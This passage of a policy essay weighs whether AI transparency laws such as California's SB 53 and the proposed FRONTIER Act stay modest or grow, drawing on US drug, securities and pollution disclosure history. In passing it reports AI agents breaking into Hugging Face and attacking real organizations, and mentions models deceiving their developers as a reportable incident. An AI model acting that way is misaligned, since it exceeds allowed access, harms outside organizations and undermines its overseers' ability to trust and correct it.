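New drugs this year = 0.67 × (formulas wanted − formulas available)

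In Peltzman's model, if companies wanted 60 more formulas than existed, they would introduce about 40 that year. The model predicted about 41 new drugs per year after 1962, 25 more than companies actually introduced. Peltzman therefore attributed the whole decline to the amendments.

He then compared patients' losses and gains by estimating consumer surplus, the difference between what new drugs are worth to buyers and what buyers pay for them. He found that patients lost much more from useful drugs that never appeared than they saved by not buying useless ones. The net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

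McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on Peltzman's paper in the same journal. The paper's method has weak points. Peltzman fitted the model to only 15 years of data. Introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments, and his estimate relies on the assumption that they would have recovered without the amendments. If they had stayed at 27, the amendments would account for a drop of about 11 drugs a year instead of 25. Thalidomide could also have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a change in the law.

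A comparison with Britain makes the decline harder to dismiss. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971, a relative fall of more than half. Peltzman thought even this understated the effect, because British companies that also sold in America might have abandoned drugs that were too expensive to get through the FDA.

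The estimate of what the lost drugs were worth is more doubtful. It relies on what people bought, but Kefauver's complaint was that doctors prescribed drugs because they believed exaggerated claims. Peltzman checked his results against expert opinions of the drugs and reached the same conclusion, which is a reasonable but incomplete answer. His article omits the amendments' effects on safety, which he covered in a separate study.

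A count of new drugs also does not measure what doctors learned about them. Some companies had begun to use randomized controlled trials before 1962, but the FDA's demand for evidence made them a standard part of drug development. In these trials, chance decides which patients get the drug, so researchers can tell whether it works.

The 1962 amendments probably kept a substantial number of useful drugs off the market or delayed them, even if Peltzman overestimated the cost. They also seem to have favored large companies. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that regulation was a major reason drug development became more expensive and risky, and that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies. This supports the critics' claim about incumbents better than anything in the 1906 act, because proving that a drug works costs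 far more than printing an accurate label.

### Faster approval, but no repeal

Economists' criticism had little immediate effect. According to a 1977 essay in *Regulation*, now a Cato Institute magazine, policymakers and experts gave attempts to evaluate the amendments an "exceedingly chilly reception." People with AIDS and cancer had more success in the 1980s and early 1990s. Carpenter argues that dying patients who said the FDA was keeping drugs from them threatened the agency's moral reputation far more than statistics about delay did.

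The FDA let more patients without other options take experimental drugs. It also introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on an early sign that a drug may help, such as a shrinking tumor, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. In return, the agency agreed to decide on standard applications within 12 months and urgent ones within six, according to Harvard Magazine. Unlike before 1962, a drug is not automatically approved if the agency misses its deadline.

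The former FDA employee writing in Asterisk says that the FDA no longer lags behind Europe and has been the world's fastest reviewer in recent years. The agency has also become more willing to accept small trials, and sometimes weak evidence. In 2016 a senior official overruled her staff to approve a muscular dystrophy drug with little proof that it worked. During the COVID-19 pandemic the FDA authorized vaccines in record time, which *Peltzman Revisited* credits with "unprecedented net benefits".

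Officials and Congress have loosened the licensing system a good deal, but Congress has never abolished it. The loosening didn't begin in earnest until more than twenty years after 1962, and it depended on patients who knew which drugs they were waiting for. Few members of the public would be waiting for a particular unreleased AI model, but AI companies would know exactly what a license was delaying, and they are better placed to lobby than dying patients are.

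### What each side can claim

Supporters of modest rules can fairly claim that the 1906 act prepared the way for stronger ones. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a critical review of Carpenter's book, notes that the act gave limited powers to the bureau that became the FDA. By 1933 the agency's officials had spent decades losing cases and knew which words in the law had to change. Britain had no official safety review for most new drugs until after thalidomide, about 25 years later than the United States. But Britain had not suffered the Elixir disaster, so the early agency may not explain the whole difference.

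The process was slow, and evidence alone was not enough. Officials knew by 1911 that they couldn't stop false promises of a cure, but they had no workable power to do so until 1938. The ban on dangerous drugs came 32 years after the 1906 act. For most of that time, the act looks more like a substitute for stronger rules, and it may have reassured people who would have demanded more if they had known how little it did. Cavers writes that the public was unaware of how limited its protection was.

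Critics are right that a labelling law can lead to licensing, and that licensing can last for generations, but their account of how this happened is weaker. Each step from the 1906 act to an approval system needed a new statute, and the powers over drugs barely grew for 25 years after 1912. The 1938 rule also addressed the specific failure that had just killed more than 100 people. The requirement to prove effectiveness, which Congress added in 1962, fits the ratchet better, because the disaster that got it passed had little to do with effectiveness. But whatever the requirement's drawbacks, the later discovery of 1,000 ineffective products suggests that Congress had found a real problem.

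The 56 years from 1906 to 1962 are a poor guide to how fast AI law might move. In 1933 the drafters doubted that anyone could run a licensing system for drugs, but legislators today can copy one. Officials in the Trump administration were already comparing AI review to drug approval in 2026.

The early FDA could buy a dangerous remedy in a shop, test it in its own laboratory and display the bottle in its "Chamber of Horrors" exhibit. California's Office of Emergency Services would have trouble assembling a similar exhibit because it depends on confidential reports from AI companies.

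## Disclosure rules that stayed disclosure rules: US securities law

American drug law took 56 years to move from requiring accurate labels to requiring approval before sale. Companies that offer shares to the public have had to file disclosures with the federal government since 1933, but Congress has never given federal officials a general power to reject an offering because they think it is a bad investment. Securities law is the best precedent for anyone who expects AI transparency laws to remain transparency laws, although its disclosure rules have become far more demanding.

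### Why Congress chose disclosure

The stronger rules came first. In 1911 Joseph Dolley, the Kansas bank commissioner, persuaded his state's legislature to act against promoters who sold shares backed by nothing more than "so many feet of blue sky" (Legal History Blog, 2023). A court could help investors only after they had lost their money, but Dolley's law let officials stop the sale. They could bar a security if they found the company's plans or contracts unfair or oppressive, or if they doubted that buyers would earn a "fair return", according to the Wisconsin Department of Financial Institutions' *A Brief History of Securities Regulation*. Under this approach, called merit review, officials can bar a company from selling a security even if it tells investors the whole truth.

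The Heritage Foundation reports that 23 states had passed some form of "blue sky law" within two years, and that all but one of the 48 states had one by 1933. Not every state copied the Kansas test, and a state could do little about a promoter who sold shares to its residents by mail from outside its borders.

After the crash of 1929, Congress considered a federal version of merit review. The Senate approved a proposal that would have let the government decide which companies could issue securities (Platt 2024, *The Administrative Origins of Mandatory Disclosure*). Congress instead passed a rival bill that required companies to disclose the facts and left the judgment to investors.

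Part of the reason was that a House committee blamed sellers who made "promises of easy wealth" and left out the facts a buyer needed (quoted in *In Defense of a Federally Mandated Disclosure System*). The law professor Paul Mahoney disagrees and calls the idea that earlier disclosure was inadequate "demonstrably wrong". President Roosevelt also worried that investors would treat federal review as a guarantee. He wanted to add the principle "Let the seller also beware" to "let the buyer beware" (Time's *Caveat Venditor*). The Securities Act of 1933 made it illegal to tell a buyer that the government had approved a security.

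Congress passed the act during the Depression, so a severe crisis can produce a fairly modest rule. The act also left the state laws in force, so a company could meet the federal requirements and still fail merit review in Kansas.

### One offering, from filing to lawsuit

A company that wants to sell new shares to the public files a registration statement that describes its business, finances, managers and risks, and includes accounts certified by an independent accountant. Under the law as written in 1933, the statement took effect after 20 days unless the agency started formal proceedings over an important error or omission. New drugs after 1938 and new chemicals after 1976 reached the market under similar deadlines.

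The 20-day deadline for securities statements held for about two months. When the first batch of statements arrived in July 1933, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which ran the system before Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found all of them deficient and recommended formal action against every company. Baldwin Bane, the mid-level official in charge, instead sent the companies letters explaining what was wrong and inviting them to correct it. The companies needed more than 20 days, so he had them file a trivial amendment, which restarted the 20-day period. Once the staff were satisfied, the agency could "accelerate" the statement's effective date.

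Congress had considered and rejected giving the agency this power to accelerate. James Landis, who helped write the act and later chaired the SEC, called the letters an "extra-legal development". Companies complied because the alternative was a public proceeding that could ruin the sale. Congress wrote acceleration into the law in 1940, and the SEC still sends the letters.

Our company therefore files its statement, receives comments, revises it and perhaps receives more. The staff might ask why the company counts certain contracts as income, or tell it to explain a risk more clearly. The SEC rarely needs its formal powers. Of 32,312 statements filed between 1955 and 1971, it issued stop orders against 66, about 0.2%, while companies withdrew 546 in response to comments.

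Suppose the SEC lets the sale go ahead, and six months later a newspaper reports that the company invented its largest customer. The shares fall to $12. People who bought them in the offering can sue the company, its directors, the banks that sold the shares, and the accountants for the part they certified, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Everyone except the company has a defense if they investigated properly and had good reason to believe the statement. The claims could reach $400 million, less any part of the fall that the defendants prove had another cause. Under California's SB 53, the penalty for a false statement about catastrophic risk is at most $1 million per violation, however much damage the statement does.

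### What gives financial disclosure its force

| Source of pressure | Securities law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable information | Companies follow common accounting standards | Each company chooses its own tests and how to describe them |
| Outside checks | Independent accountants audit the accounts | Not required, though Illinois has adopted audits |
| Private lawsuits | Investors can sue over important false statements | Only the Attorney General can seek the law's penalties |
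| Agency staff | More than 280 SEC professionals review filings and can hold up an offering | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the law gives it no power to demand more |
| Readers who act | Investors can refuse to buy, or sell | Customers and legislators may respond, but often have little direct reason to |

Legislators could copy most of this. Congress turned down a proposal for government auditors in 1933 and relied on private accountants whom companies choose and pay. AI audits in Illinois will work the same way. An agency can also start small. Bane's division began with about a dozen employees, and by 1952 he had a staff of 175.

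Common standards would take longer to develop for AI, because accountants had been measuring profits for generations before 1933, while AI researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities.

The hardest part of securities disclosure to reproduce for AI is an audience that acts on the information. An investor who learns that a company is nearly bankrupt protects her own money by not buying its shares. But a business that learns that its AI supplier has poor safeguards against misuse may keep buying, because the victims of an attack would mostly be other people. An AI company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about a safety problem only if it matters to the company's finances, even if the problem endangers other people.

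The SEC didn't publish Bane's letters until 2004, so a company that wanted to know how officials read the rules had to hire lawyers who had received many of them. Adolf Berle, a former adviser to Roosevelt, complained in 1937 that the big Wall Street law firms were collecting twice their usual fees because of this. Platt thinks the secrecy helps explain Mahoney's finding that the 1933 act made underwriting more concentrated and more profitable for elite firms. California also keeps AI incident reports confidential, which could give a similar advantage to the companies with the most experience dealing with its officials.

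### Did disclosure help investors?

The economist George Stigler thought the SEC's admirers had never checked whether it helped investors. Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, compared large new issues of industrial shares from 1923 to 1928 with those from 1949 to 1955, after the SEC had begun regulating new issues. He measured each share against the market. A new share that rose 50% while the market doubled would score 75, because its buyers had three-quarters of what the average share would have given them.

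| Years after issue | Average score, 1923–28 | Average score, 1949–55 | Spread, 1923–28 | Spread, 1949–55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 43.7 | 23.9 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 27.7 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 | 43.7 | 31.0 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 30.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 | 65.1 | 38.9 |

(The spread is the standard deviation, and these are the figures as Stigler first published them.)

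New shares were a poor investment in both periods, and after one year the averages were almost identical. The later issues did significantly better only in the third and fourth years. Stigler put most weight on the first year because buyers of speculative shares soon have better information than the prospectus provides. He also pointed out that a third of the earlier issues came out in 1928, just before the crash. He concluded that investors had gained little.

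Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected errors in the table and found that the later issues did better in all five years, while Stigler's own recalculation showed this in four, as the legal scholar Joel Seligman recounts. Some of these differences were too small to be statistically significant. Seligman adds that Stigler ignored dividends and didn't compare shares that were equally sensitive to the market.

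The fall in the spread may be more important than the averages. Friend and Herman argued that better-informed buyers get fewer surprises, so prices should vary less afterwards. Stigler's less flattering explanation was that the SEC had kept new companies out. Companies less than three years old made 38 of 53 common share issues between 1923 and 1927, but only 6 of 26 between 1949 and 1954. Disclosure was working if investors avoided young companies because they could finally see the risks, but it was protecting incumbents if young companies stayed away because registration cost too much. Stigler's data don't show which happened, and a depression and a world war came between his periods.

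George Benston avoided that problem in *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) by comparing companies at the same time. Roughly three-fifths of the companies he studied on the New York Stock Exchange had already published their sales figures before a 1934 act required it. If the requirement had revealed much, the shares of the other companies should have reacted differently, but Benston found no significant difference. This is better evidence than Stigler's, but the test is narrow. Most of the companies that kept their sales secret already published their profits, so investors had less to learn. And if the law deterred fraud at every listed company, both groups would have benefited, and comparing them would not show it.

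Congress provided a better test in 1964, when it extended the rules to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of on an exchange. The change generally applied to companies with more than $1 million in assets and at least 750 shareholders. Many had disclosed much less than listed companies, which had followed the rules since 1934. In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) found that the shares of the most affected companies rose about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. Between the first proposal and the date the law took effect, the returns on these shares were 11.5 to 22.1 percentage points higher than those of similar listed companies that the law didn't affect.

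In a shorter version of the study, Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) conclude that these gains greatly exceeded the cost of complying. Some of the gains may have come from the companies' managers, who could no longer enrich themselves as easily at shareholders' expense, so the gain to society could be smaller. A longer period also makes it more likely that something other than the law moved the prices. I still give this study the most weight of the three because it has a comparison group and looks at companies that had a lot left to disclose.

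### How far the rules grew

The volume of disclosure kept increasing, and after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom Congress went beyond disclosure. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting and other work for it, so it had a lot to lose by objecting to the accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 passed the Senate 99 to 0 and the House 423 to 3. It did several things:

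- It created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and stopped them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.
- Chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify the accounts.
- Companies must assess their own financial controls, and an auditor must check the assessment.
- Listed companies need an audit committee of independent directors, and companies can no longer make most kinds of loans to their executives.

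A ban on loans goes beyond disclosure because it restricts what a company can do, so the critics' prediction that disclosure duties grow into something more is partly right. But even after a scandal of this size, Congress didn't ask the SEC to decide which companies deserved investors' money. It later loosened some of the rules. In 2010 it permanently exempted the smallest public companies from the auditor's check of their controls, and in 2012 it gave newly listed companies lighter duties for up to five years.

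Merit review returned in a small way through Bane's letters. In the 1940s and 1950s the SEC refused to accelerate some offerings it disliked even when the companies disclosed everything, such as offerings by companies that promised to cover their directors' legal liability. Platt also cites reports that the agency recently discouraged some cryptocurrency companies from going public by sending them comments for more than a year. Officials could do this because they could delay an offering. SB 53 lets a developer publish its report on the day it releases a model, so California's officials have no similar delay to bargain with.

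The states lost much of their power. In 1980 Massachusetts kept residents from buying Apple's first public shares because officials thought they were too risky. Opponents of such merit review could cite the gains those residents missed, and supporters could rarely answer with specific losses it had prevented. In 1996 the National Securities Markets Improvement Act ended state merit review for shares on the main national exchanges, for mutual funds and for many private offerings. States can still prosecute fraud and collect notices and fees, and many still review the merits of smaller, unlisted offerings.

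Federal disclosure law therefore helped displace stronger state rules, but only after 63 years. By 1996 Congress could point to an experienced federal agency and decades of audited accounts. It would have neither to point to if an AI law blocked state rules on its first day.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Financial disclosure mainly protects the people who use it. A 1986 pollution law is closer to AI safety, because it concerns harm to people who may never do business with the company. Congress passed it after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in December 1984. The law made American manufacturers report each year how much they released of about 300 toxic chemicals, listing each chemical's releases into the air, water and land. The requirement applied to plants with at least ten employees that handled more than a set amount of a listed chemical. EPA put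 the reports in a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory.

The law set no limit on releases. It didn't require new measurements either, so a plant without monitoring data could submit a reasonable estimate.

Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, counting only the industries and chemicals that the inventory covered throughout. Publicity probably caused some of this decline. Monsanto promised in 1988, before the first national figures came out, to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day EPA released the first data. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

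But other things changed at the same time. Congress tightened the rules on hazardous air pollutants in 1990, and in 1991 EPA began a voluntary program to reduce 17 of the chemicals. Companies could also report less without polluting less, by changing how they estimated releases or by switching to chemicals that weren't on the list. A plant that fell just below the reporting threshold disappeared from the data even if it still polluted. Lori Bennear calculated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this threshold effect could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. The inventory probably did reduce pollution, but by much less than the headline figure.

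The inventory is still a disclosure rule and has never contained binding limits. EPA nearly doubled the list of chemicals in the 1990s and added industries such as mining and electricity generation. In 2006 it let more companies file shorter reports, but Congress reversed the change three years later. The inventory's first data showed that more than two billion pounds of toxic chemicals went into the air in a year, which helped supporters of the 1990 clean air amendments argue for binding limits in that law.

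### The precedents nobody studies

Many researchers have studied securities law and the Toxics Release Inventory, but most rules that stay small attract little attention. Historians write about the 1906 drug act because it led to the modern FDA, and about the air pollution act of 1955 because of what Congress did in 1970. A two-page law that paid for some research and then expired would be hard to find.

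Suppose, for example, that legislators pass 100 modest rules, of which 20 grow into binding ones and 80 don't. Researchers write about 16 of the 20 that grew and 8 of the 80 that didn't. Someone who read those 24 histories would conclude that two-thirds of modest rules grow, when the true figure is one in five.

The bias can also run the other way. People who like disclosure tend to cite cases where it seems to have worked, so they may overlook rules that companies ignored or legislators quietly repealed. A fairer method would be to list every disclosure law that a group of legislatures passed in a given year, then check what had become of each one 20 years later. Researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as growth, because the Toxics Release Inventory would count as a rule that stayed small if they looked only at its own text, but as a stepping stone if they included the 1990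 amendments.

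## Signs to watch in AI law, and what they show so far

It is too early to know what will become of the AI transparency laws over 20 years, but some signs of whether they are substitutes, stepping stones or ratchets should appear within a few years.

| Sign | If transparency laws are substitutes | If they are stepping stones | If they are ratchets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendments to duties | Legislators cut duties or leave them alone, even after alarming reports | Legislators add duties after alarming reports and cut useless ones | Legislators add duties whatever the reports contain |
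| Enforcement and agency budgets | Few cases and a small staff | Spending follows the number and seriousness of incidents | Spending grows even in quiet years |
| Opponents who call existing law sufficient | They win even when the evidence is against them | They win only when the evidence supports them | They lose even when the evidence supports them |
| Thresholds | They rise, or stay put while cheaper models become dangerous | They follow the danger, up or down | They fall until they cover companies with harmless models |
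| Sunset clauses | The law lapses, or legislators renew it without using the reports | Legislators decide on renewal by what the reports showed | Legislators renew and widen the law as a matter of routine |
| Covered companies and new entrants | Few companies have duties, and newcomers keep arriving | Coverage follows the dangerous models, and newcomers keep arriving | Coverage spreads, and newcomers become rarer |
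| Feared harms do not appear | Little changes, because the rules were weak anyway | Rules loosen | Rules stay or tighten |

After an alarming year, legislators will add rules whether the first law was a stepping stone or a ratchet. The difference shows only after reassuring years, in whether they loosen the rules. Because 2026 was an alarming year, it can help show whether the first law is a substitute for further rules, but it can show very little about whether growth in AI law would follow the evidence.

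A year without incident reports will also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the models were safe or that problems were missed. Telling which is true requires evidence about the models from someone other than their developers.

### What the states have adopted

| Law or bill | Disclosure | Outside audit | Minimum safety standard | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frameworks, model reports, incidents within 15 days | None | None | None |
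| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Similar, but incidents within 72 hours | None | None | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar, but incidents within 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress | Similar, but frameworks must meet federal minimum requirements | Every year for large developers; continuing assessment for the largest | A benchmark for assessors | Temporary orders by the Secretary of Commerce |

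California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their text, but the later two are somewhat stricter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations, compared with $1 million in California. New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them, and New York's law allows officials to write further rules.

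The RAISE Act therefore goes further than SB 53, but it is weaker than the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025. It drops that bill's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and cuts the maximum penalty to a tenth. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53, which California had enacted in the meantime.

This is probably the best evidence of substitution so far. A stronger bill had already passed both houses in New York, and California's weaker SB 53 gave Governor Hochul a respectable text to replace it with. Whether SB 53 kept New York from getting a stronger law depends on whether Hochul would otherwise have signed the June bill. If she would have vetoed it, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047, then SB 53 saved the RAISE Act by giving her a version she could accept.

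Illinois is evidence of the opposite because it adopted the audits that California had dropped. It did so before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the breach can't explain the decision. But Illinois has no system for licensing auditors, so a company can hire one that nobody has vetted.

Early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have licensed independent verification organizations, private bodies that check AI developers' safety practices. The version the state enacted in 2026 only tells a legislative commission to study the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

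Two California bills dealt with the same problem. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors and rules to keep them independent of the companies they audit, but it would not have required developers to hire one.

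In these versions, neither bill would have required developers to get permission before releasing a model. SB 813 could even have weakened the pressure on developers if certifiers had granted legal protection too easily. AB 1405 fits the stepping-stone prediction better, because a later audit law would work only if there were competent auditors.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed federal proposal. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it:

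- A frontier developer, defined much as in SB 53, publishes a report on each new model and reports critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It publishes and follows a safety framework, registers with the government and undergoes an annual independent audit of its compliance. The public gets a redacted copy of the audit.
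- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire an independent verification organization to assess its safety practices continuously.

These tiers depend on a company's size, so they can miss the most dangerous model. A company with $4 billion in revenue and $15 billion in AI spending would need an annual audit but no continuing assessment, even if its model were the most capable.

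The act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. This would close one of SB 53's gaps, because a company could no longer publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing. Violations could cost up to $1 million per day, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million, whereas under SB 53 a single violation costs at most $1 million however long it lasts.

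The Under Secretary would also license the verification organizations, which could see a developer's unredacted records at any time. They would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This test is closer to a safety standard than anything in the state laws, but it is loose, because two careful assessors could disagree about how much a scientific discovery is worth or how to weigh it against a small chance of an epidemic. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the developer's explicit duty is to hire an assessor and cooperate. The summary mentions no automatic ban after a bad assessment.

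A stop requires a more serious finding. An organization that concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, in two stages:

1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and expires after 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
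2. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.

One order of each kind, back to back, would therefore stop a model for 135 days. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Congress receives a copy of every order. Disobeying an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day, which is about 18% of daily revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year. A willful violation is also a crime.

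The act would license auditors, but not developers. A company could release a model without anyone's approval, and if officials did nothing, the model would stay on the market. In this respect the act resembles the 1976 chemicals law more than modern drug law, although the verification organizations would give officials far better information than the EPA had.

People who fear a ratchet could reply that the government would end up with a register of large developers, licensed inspectors and a legal procedure for stopping models. Congress could then turn this into licensing with a short amendment that made companies wait for the inspectors' approval. This concern is reasonable, and such an amendment would follow the cost-lowering route that Volokh describes. But the act also restrains the government, because its emergency orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier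 model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI had criticized the use of powers never designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company.

### How the bill has changed

The sponsors revised their June discussion draft over seven weeks, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. Some changes strengthen the draft, and others weaken it.

| | June draft | July bill |
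|---|---|---|
| Main revenue threshold | $500 million | $50 million, plus $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Independent checks | Every six months for all large developers | Annual audits for large developers; continuing assessment only for very large ones |
| Deception of the developer by a model | Not a reportable incident | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
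| Emergency orders | Not among the draft's main frontier duties | Included |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Not in the bill's nine sections |
| Expiry of transparency and audit duties | After three years | None in the sponsors' summary |

The missing whistleblower section may mean little, because the sponsors split the June draft into several bills. The end date for the draft's transparency and audit duties matters more, because without it one of the clearest signs in the first table would never appear. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that these duties would have lapsed unless Congress renewed them. Congress would have had to decide in about 2029 whether the reports had been worth having.

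Thresholds also give the ratchet prediction little support so far. The bill would let the Under Secretary raise but not lower them, and the state laws still put their main duties on large companies. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies that the June threshold would have covered. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said the July bill covers only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

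It is too early to tell whether the rules keep newcomers out. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies would try even without regulation, so a fall in the number of new frontier developers wouldn't prove that the rules were responsible. A better test would compare companies just below and just above a threshold. If companies held their spending slightly under $1 billion, or sold themselves to a larger rival when they reached it, the duties would be the likely reason.

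Budgets provide almost no evidence yet. The June draft would have given $300 million over three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models with companies that volunteer, but sponsors can promise such sums without finding the money. For SB 53, the number of people California assigns to read incident reports would be better evidence than the number of new duties legislators propose.

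The bill is still far from becoming law. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Instead, Trahan spent November rewriting the bill. The next Congress will have to start again, but with more support for the idea, since the bill had gone from five co-sponsors to 11 by mid-November.

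### What opponents say about existing law

If transparency laws were working as substitutes, companies would be telling legislators that SB 53 had dealt with the problem. Companies and industry groups have made a few similar arguments. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* reports that OpenAI asked Newsom to treat it as compliant with California's requirements because it had signed the EU's voluntary code. Industry groups also cited California's older whistleblower law in arguing against the new protections in SB 53.

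More often, opponents complain that there are too many laws. In May 2026, the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast. He signed it anyway. This complaint can also block stronger state rules, but opponents who make it concede that somebody should regulate.

Disclosure and audits now have support they lacked in 2024. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both back them. That makes an audit law more likely, but it is weak evidence about licensing, on which the same groups disagree.

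### Where rules have weakened

Colorado's replacement of its 2024 AI Act is one of three events in 2026 that count against the idea that AI rules only grow. The 2024 act regulated the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast).

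The European Union also delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The rules were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. One of the European Commission's reasons was that the technical standards companies would need weren't ready. The delay left in place the EU's separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

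Colorado replaced the duties in its old act before they took effect, and the European duties had not taken effect either. Legislators were responding to expected compliance costs and political pressure, with no record of how the rules performed. Neither case therefore tests what happens when feared harms fail to appear. Both do show that an enacted AI law can be weakened before it has gained supporters among officials, auditors or compliant companies. A duty that has been in force for ten years may be harder to remove.

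Utah's HB 286, which the White House opposed, did not become law. Besides the duties it shared with SB 53, it would have required large developers to publish a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors were likely to use, according to Broadband Breakfast. Keith reports that its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, withdrew it and plans to bring it back.

After opposing the White House, Fiefia still beat a sitting Republican senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote, though voters may have had many reasons for choosing him. He says Utah's legislators are now considering whether audits should be mandatory and how to stop auditors from favoring the companies that pay them. A state can therefore start debating audits without first passing a transparency law.

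### Did SB 53 cause any of this?

In the months after California passed SB 53, Anthropic announced a model with unusual hacking abilities, AI agents attacked real organizations, and Democrats won control of Congress. Any of these could have led to stricter bills even without SB 53.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to submit powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. This is much closer to licensing than the FRONTIER Act is. But SB 53 does not explain the proposal, because the senators introduced it in September 2025, the month California enacted SB 53, and Hawley had supported licensing since 2023.

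The incoming Congress has even stronger proposals, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns after certain catastrophic incidents. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in the House and wants independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them. His victory may help bring California's approach to Washington. But he tried to pass binding rules with SB 1047 before he wrote SB 53, so SB 53 didn't give him the idea of binding rules.

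Shared wording is better evidence of influence, but only if it is distinctive. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, but this is weak evidence because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used that number. Their definitions of catastrophic risk are stronger evidence, because both set the threshold at more than about 50 deaths or serious injuries, whereas New York's original bill used 100, and both list almost the same three ways a model could contribute to such harm. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the June draft's frontier provisions "borrow heavily" from the state laws.

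SB 53 therefore almost certainly affected the federal bill's content. This doesn't show that it made a federal law more likely, because drafters with no state law to copy would have found other definitions. Trahan says Anthropic's Mythos model led her to support the bill. Her office's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) cites the Clean Air Act and a children's privacy law as models for sharing enforcement between federal and state officials.

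It would be stronger evidence if legislators cited the reports themselves. If a committee proposed mandatory monitoring because incident reports showed that companies kept discovering failures weeks late, the reports would have contributed something that press coverage of Hugging Face didn't. California's first annual incident summary isn't due until 2027, so the laws and bills of 2026 can't have been a response to it. Researchers could search committee analyses from 2027 onwards and count how often they rely on mandatory reports, voluntary disclosures or news stories.

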